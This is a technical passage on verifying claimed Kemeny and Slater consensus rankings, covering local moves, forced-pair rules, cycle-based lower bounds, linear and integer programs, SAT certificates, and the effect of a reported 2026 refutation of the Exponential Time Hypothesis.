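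## Checking a claimed consensus in practice

Because recognition is coNP-complete, no polynomial-time algorithm can check every claim that a ranking is a consensus, unless P equals NP. Many individual claims are still easy to check. Finding a ranking with a better score disproves a claim, and finding a lower bound equal to the claimed ranking's score proves it. It makes sense to start with the fastest checks.

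### Recomputing the score and moving candidates

The first step is to compute the margin of every pair, which takes 99,000 comparisons for 20 voters and 100 candidates. The Kemeny score is the sum of the minority counts and the backward margins. If the claimed ranking has no backward arcs, it is a consensus under both rules and needs no further checking.

Otherwise, a checker can take one candidate at a time and try it in every other position. Each step up or down changes the cost by a single margin, so trying every position for every candidate takes only about *m*² additions. *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) reports that Slater and Alway improved rankings this way in 1961. If any move lowers the cost, the claim is false. If none does, the claim may still be false, because an improvement may require several candidates to move together, as in the false claim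 built from the path with edges *ab* and *bc*.

Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, prove a property that gives a stronger test. Every stretch of consecutive candidates in a Kemeny consensus must itself be a consensus for those candidates alone, since otherwise reordering the stretch would improve the whole ranking. For stretches of two, each candidate must beat or tie the next one. A stretch of eight has 40,320 possible orders, so a computer can easily test all 93 such stretches in a ranking of 100 candidates. This test can also miss a false claim if every improvement involves a longer stretch.

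### Splitting the election

Sometimes the candidates fall into groups such that everyone in an earlier group beats everyone in a later one. Every consensus then ranks the groups in this order. If a ranking violated it, some candidate would stand directly above a member of an earlier group, and swapping the two would reduce the total disagreement. This property, which Truchon called the extended Condorcet criterion, holds for both rules, and the groups can be found in about *m*² steps. A claimed consensus that breaks the order is false, and any other can be checked separately within each group.

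Blocks of similar candidates can split the election further. To find one, Conitzer starts with two candidates and repeatedly adds every outsider that beats one member of the set and loses to another. If the set stops growing before it contains all the candidates, it is a block. Trying every starting pair will find such a block if one exists.

If a claimed Slater ranking keeps a block together, we can check the order inside the block separately, then treat the block as one weighted candidate. If the ranking splits the block, we can gather the pieces using the moves from the proof of the lemma on blocks. If this reduces the number of disagreements with the pairwise majorities, the claim is false. Otherwise, the number stays the same, and we can check the gathered ranking instead.

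For the Kemeny rule, the members of a block must also have equal margins against each outsider. Suppose four voters cast *abcd*, three cast *dbca*, one casts *cadb* and one casts *cdab*. The margins are:

| Arc | Margin |
|---|---|
| *a* → *b* | 3 |
| *b* → *c* | 5 |
| *c* → *d* | 3 |
| *a* → *d* | 1 |
| *d* → *b* | 1 |
| *c* → *a* | 1 |

Candidates *a* and *d* both beat *b* and lose to *c*, so they form a block for the Slater rule. The only Slater consensus is *cadb*. But *a* beats *b* by 3 and *d* beats *b* by only 1, so *a* and *d* are not a block for the Kemeny rule. The best ranking that keeps them together has a Kemeny score of 24, while *abcd* scores 22.

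### Pairs with a forced order

To prove that *abcd* is the Kemeny consensus in this election, we can show that every consensus must order certain pairs the same way. Suppose that a ranking has *c* above *b*. We can move *b* up to just above *c*, or *c* down to just below *b*. Either move gains 5 on the pair itself. If both *a* and *d* are between *b* and *c*, either move loses a total of 4 on the pairs involving *a* and *d*. If only one of them is in between, one of the moves loses only 1. So some move always improves the ranking, and every consensus has *b* above *c*.

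Phung and Hamel turn this argument into a general rule. Write δ(*x*, *y*) for the margin of *x* over *y*, which is negative if *y* wins. Then *x* is above *y* in every consensus if

$$\delta(x,y) \;>\; \min_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\;\sum_{z}\max\bigl(0,\;\alpha\,\delta(y,z)+(1-\alpha)\,\delta(z,x)\bigr).$$

The sum runs over all candidates *z* that could stand between *y* and *x*. The number α weights the two possible moves. If the weighted average of their effects is an improvement, at least one of the moves improves the ranking. We take the maximum with 0 because we do not know which candidates are actually in between.

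The margin of *b* over *c* is 5 and the sum is 4 for every α, so the rule puts *b* above *c*. It also puts *a* above *b* and *c* above *d*, where the margin is 3 and the smallest sum is 1. Only *abcd* agrees with all three pairs, so the claim is true. This ranking goes against the majority on two other pairs, since *c* beats *a* and *d* beats *b*, but the three forced pairs determine their order.

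Each pair the rule settles leaves fewer candidates to consider for the remaining pairs, so the rule is worth applying repeatedly. All the calculations can use whole numbers, which avoids rounding errors.

### Disjoint cycles that prove a claim

The rule for forced pairs cannot help when a pair appears in one order in some consensus and in the reverse order in another. An example is the claim that *abcdefg* is a consensus of the three votes *abcdefg*, *egbdfac* and *fcgdaeb*. The voters split 2 to 1 on all 21 pairs. Each candidate beats those one, two and four places later in the alphabet, with *a* following *g*. These majorities form the seven-vertex quadratic-residue tournament from Alon's proof, with the numbers 6, 5, …, 0 renamed *a*, *b*, …, *g*.

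The minority counts add up to 21, so no ranking can score below 21. In *Lower Bounds on Kemeny Rank Aggregation with Non-Strict Rankings*, Akbari and Escobedo credit this bound, the simplest one, to Davenport and Kalagnanam. The claimed ranking scores 28 because it has seven backward arcs.

Cycles can close the gap. Every ranking goes against at least one arc in each cycle, so each cycle adds at least its smallest margin to the cost. If no two cycles share an arc, we can add up these amounts without counting any disagreement twice. The seven-candidate tournament splits completely into seven such cycles:

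| Cycle | Its backward arc in *abcdefg* |
|---|---|
| *a* → *b* → *d* → *a* | *d* → *a* |
| *b* → *c* → *e* → *b* | *e* → *b* |
| *c* → *d* → *f* → *c* | *f* → *c* |
| *d* → *e* → *g* → *d* | *g* → *d* |
| *e* → *f* → *a* → *e* | *f* → *a* |
| *f* → *g* → *b* → *f* | *g* → *b* |
| *g* → *a* → *c* → *g* | *g* → *a* |

Every ranking therefore has at least seven backward arcs and a score of at least 28, so the claim is true. Anyone can check this proof by hand, without scoring the other 5,039 rankings. Each pair of votes is at distance 14, so the other two votes also have a score of 28 and are consensuses.

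Such cycles may be hard to find. Akbari and Escobedo use only cycles of length three and look for a good set by adding and swapping cycles, because choosing the best set is itself a difficult optimisation problem. Bessy, Bougeret and Thiebaut (2018), in *(Arc-disjoint) cycle packing in tournament*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tournament has a set of arc-disjoint cycles equal in number to the arcs of some feedback arc set. Such a set of cycles is a short proof that the feedback arc set is minimum, but many tournaments have no such proof.

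### When disjoint cycles fall short

Disjoint cycles give too low a bound even in the nine-voter election. All its cycles go through the arc from *b* to *c*, so no two are disjoint. A single cycle raises the bound from 20 to 21, but the score of *abcd* is 22. The arc *b* → *c* has margin 5, and the cycle *a* → *b* → *c* → *a* uses only 1 of it. The remaining 4 are enough for the cycle *d* → *b* → *c* → *d*, which adds another 1 and brings the bound to 22.

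*Improved Bounds for Computing Kemeny Rankings* (Conitzer, Davenport and Kalagnanam, 2006) introduced bounds based on cycles and on linear programs, and showed which are stronger. In the method of leftover margins, each new cycle uses as much as possible of the margins left by earlier cycles. Akbari and Escobedo note that the resulting bound is always at least as good as the one from disjoint cycles.

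Using as much as possible can be a mistake, however. In the earlier 18-voter election, built from a triangle with vertices *a*, *b* and *c*, every arc has margin 2, and the best ranking has two backward arcs and a score of 130. Every cycle uses at least two of the three vertex arcs *a* → *a′*, *b* → *b′* and *c* → *c′*. Once one cycle has used up two of them, no other cycle is left, so the bound is only 126 + 2 = 128.

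Dividing each arc's margin among the cycles that contain it gives a better bound. The triangle's three edges give three cycles of length four, such as *a* → *a′* → *b* → *b′* → *a*, and each vertex arc lies in two of them. If each cycle uses 1 unit of margin from each of its arcs, no arc's margin of 2 is exceeded, and the bound rises to 129. Every score in this election is even, because 126 and all the margins are even. The lowest possible score is therefore 130, which proves the claim.

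### Linear programs with 3-cycle constraints

Finding the best way to divide the margins is a linear program, a problem of optimising a sum subject to linear inequalities. Polynomial algorithms can solve such problems. The usual version for rankings has a variable *x*(*a*, *b*) for each ordered pair, which is 1 if *a* is above *b* and 0 if it is below. The constraints are

$$x(a,b)+x(b,a)=1, \qquad x(a,b)+x(b,c)+x(c,a)\ge 1,$$

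and the program minimises the total disagreement with the votes. The second constraint rules out the 3-cycle in which *b* is above *a*, *c* above *b* and *a* above *c*. If all variables are 0 or 1, ruling out 3-cycles is enough to guarantee a ranking, because a tournament without 3-cycles has no cycles at all.

The linear program also allows values between 0 and 1, so its optimum can be lower than the score of any ranking. In the triangle election, it can set each vertex arc to one half, as if half of it were backward. This gives a score of 3, while the best ranking has a score of 4.

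The difference grows if we start from larger graphs in which every two vertices share an edge. With *p* vertices, a cover needs *p* − 1 of them, but the linear program still assigns one half to every vertex arc, for a total of only *p*/2. The table compares the bounds for the claims so far and for *p* = 4.

| Election | Minority counts | Disjoint cycles | Leftover margins | Linear program | Claimed score |
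|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven candidates, 3 voters | 21 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| four candidates, 9 voters | 20 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| triangle, 18 voters | 126 | 128 | 128 | 129 | 130 |
| four joined vertices, 32 voters | 432 | 436 | 436 | 436 | 438 |

In the last row, every lower bound is below the claimed score, even after rounding up to an even number. The claim is still true, so such a gap is not evidence against a claim.

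### Exact solvers and how far they reach

An integer program closes the gap by requiring every variable to be 0 or 1. The solver picks a variable with a fractional value, tries both 0 and 1, and computes a new bound for each case.

For the four joined vertices *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, one such split is enough. If *a* → *a′* is forward, the three edges at *a* give three cycles that share only that arc, so at least three other arcs are backward. If *a* → *a′* is backward, it adds one and the triangle formed by the other vertices adds at least 1.5. The total is then at least 2.5, and because it is a whole number, it is at least three. The best score is therefore 432 + 6 = 438, as claimed. In harder elections the solver has to split repeatedly, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

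With 100 candidates, the program has 4,950 pairs and 323,400 3-cycle constraints. Phung and Hamel report that from about this size, a general solver's running time quickly becomes unreasonably long and unstable. They first apply the rule for forced pairs and split the election into ordered groups, then solve each group with the commercial solver Gurobi. If only one consensus is needed rather than all of them, a variant of the rule settles more pairs.

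They tested this method on PrefLib, a public library of real preference data, using elections with up to about 1,000 candidates. It solved all but four within 300 seconds of solver time. The 569 elections in the hardest group with more than 320 candidates took an average of about 3.5 seconds each on a laptop, including preparation. The four unsolved elections each had a set of more than 200 candidates that the extended Condorcet criterion could not split.

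Phung and Hamel also generated 2,400 elections with 100 candidates and between 5 and 20 voters. The solver again failed on only four, all with five voters whose rankings were almost random. For 500 candidates, they measured only the preparation, which did not always break an election into manageable parts even when it settled most pairs. When the votes were fairly noisy, 95 per cent of pairs were forced, but the largest group still contained 498 candidates on average.

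For many real elections, the simplest check is to compute a consensus and compare its score with the claimed one. If the solver finds a lower score, recomputing that score from the votes confirms that the claim is false. Confirming a true claim requires more trust in the solver. Phung and Hamel warn that commercial solvers round their numbers and often return slightly suboptimal rankings on difficult instances. If the linear program alone is enough to settle the claim, we can avoid this risk by writing the cycles' shares as exact fractions and checking that the shares taken from each arc total no more than its margin.

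A SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, can also check the claim. The formula has a variable for each pair of candidates, two clauses for each group of three, and a condition that the score is lower than the claimed one. A satisfying assignment gives a better ranking. If there is none, many solvers can produce a proof of this that a separate, much simpler program can check. The proof may be very long, as expected for a coNP-complete problem.

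### Approximation and small optimum costs

Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's approximation scheme finds a ranking whose expected cost is at most 1 + ε times the optimum, for any chosen ε > 0. It combines single-candidate moves with a method that approximately reorders whole stretches. With *m* candidates, its running time is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,m^6 + 2^{2^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)}}\,m^4\right),$$

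where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

The scheme can expose claims that are far from optimal and show that a claimed score is within a certain percentage of the optimum, but it is impractical for confirming an exact optimum. In the seven-candidate election, distinguishing a score of 28 from one of 27 requires an ε of about 1/27. Ignoring the hidden factors, the double exponential is then 2 to the power 2²⁷, which has about 40 million digits.

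By contrast, *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, by Karpinski and Schudy, gives an algorithm that finds an exact optimum, so it can confirm true claims as well as refute false ones. For the Slater rule without ties, its running time grows exponentially only in the square root of *k*, the smallest number of backward arcs, and polynomially in the number of candidates. For the Kemeny rule, *k* is the average distance between the consensus and the votes. The algorithm is therefore fast when the voters largely agree, even if there are many candidates.

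It starts with two simplifications that are also useful to a checker. A candidate that lies in no 3-cycle can be removed, because some consensus places it below everyone who beats it and above everyone who loses to it. If we are looking for a Slater ranking with fewer than *k* backward arcs, every arc in at least *k* 3-cycles must be backward. Those cycles share no other arc, so a ranking that keeps this one forward has to make a different arc backward in each of them.

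After these steps, the algorithm computes a reasonably good ranking and a narrow range of possible positions for each candidate. It then builds the best ranking from the top down, considering only sets of candidates that fit these ranges. But when the votes are close to random, the ranges are wide and the method loses its advantage.

### Lower bounds that lost their support

Karpinski and Schudy also argued that their running time is close to the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis states that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses of three literals, takes exponential time in the number of variables. Karp's construction turns a graph with *p* vertices into a weighted tournament whose optimum cost is at most proportional to *p*². An algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than the square root of this cost would solve vertex cover in less than exponential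 time, contradicting the hypothesis. Bessy and colleagues used the same assumption to obtain a similar lower bound for finding disjoint cycles.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm for 3-SAT. Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) for *n* variables. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discuss this result and one by Anthropic in their blog, *Computational Complexity*. The lower bounds for rankings and disjoint cycles still follow from the hypothesis, but because it is false, they are no longer a reason to think that faster algorithms are impossible.

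The refutation does not itself provide a faster way to check a consensus. A formula with one variable for each pair of candidates has about *m*²/2 variables, and for large *m* the new algorithm's running time on it is longer than that of trying all *m*! rankings. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, also calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves the main theorem's bound amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

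The NP-completeness and coNP-completeness proofs do not depend on the hypothesis, so they remain valid however quickly 3-SAT can be solved. The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so it leaves open whether P equals NP.
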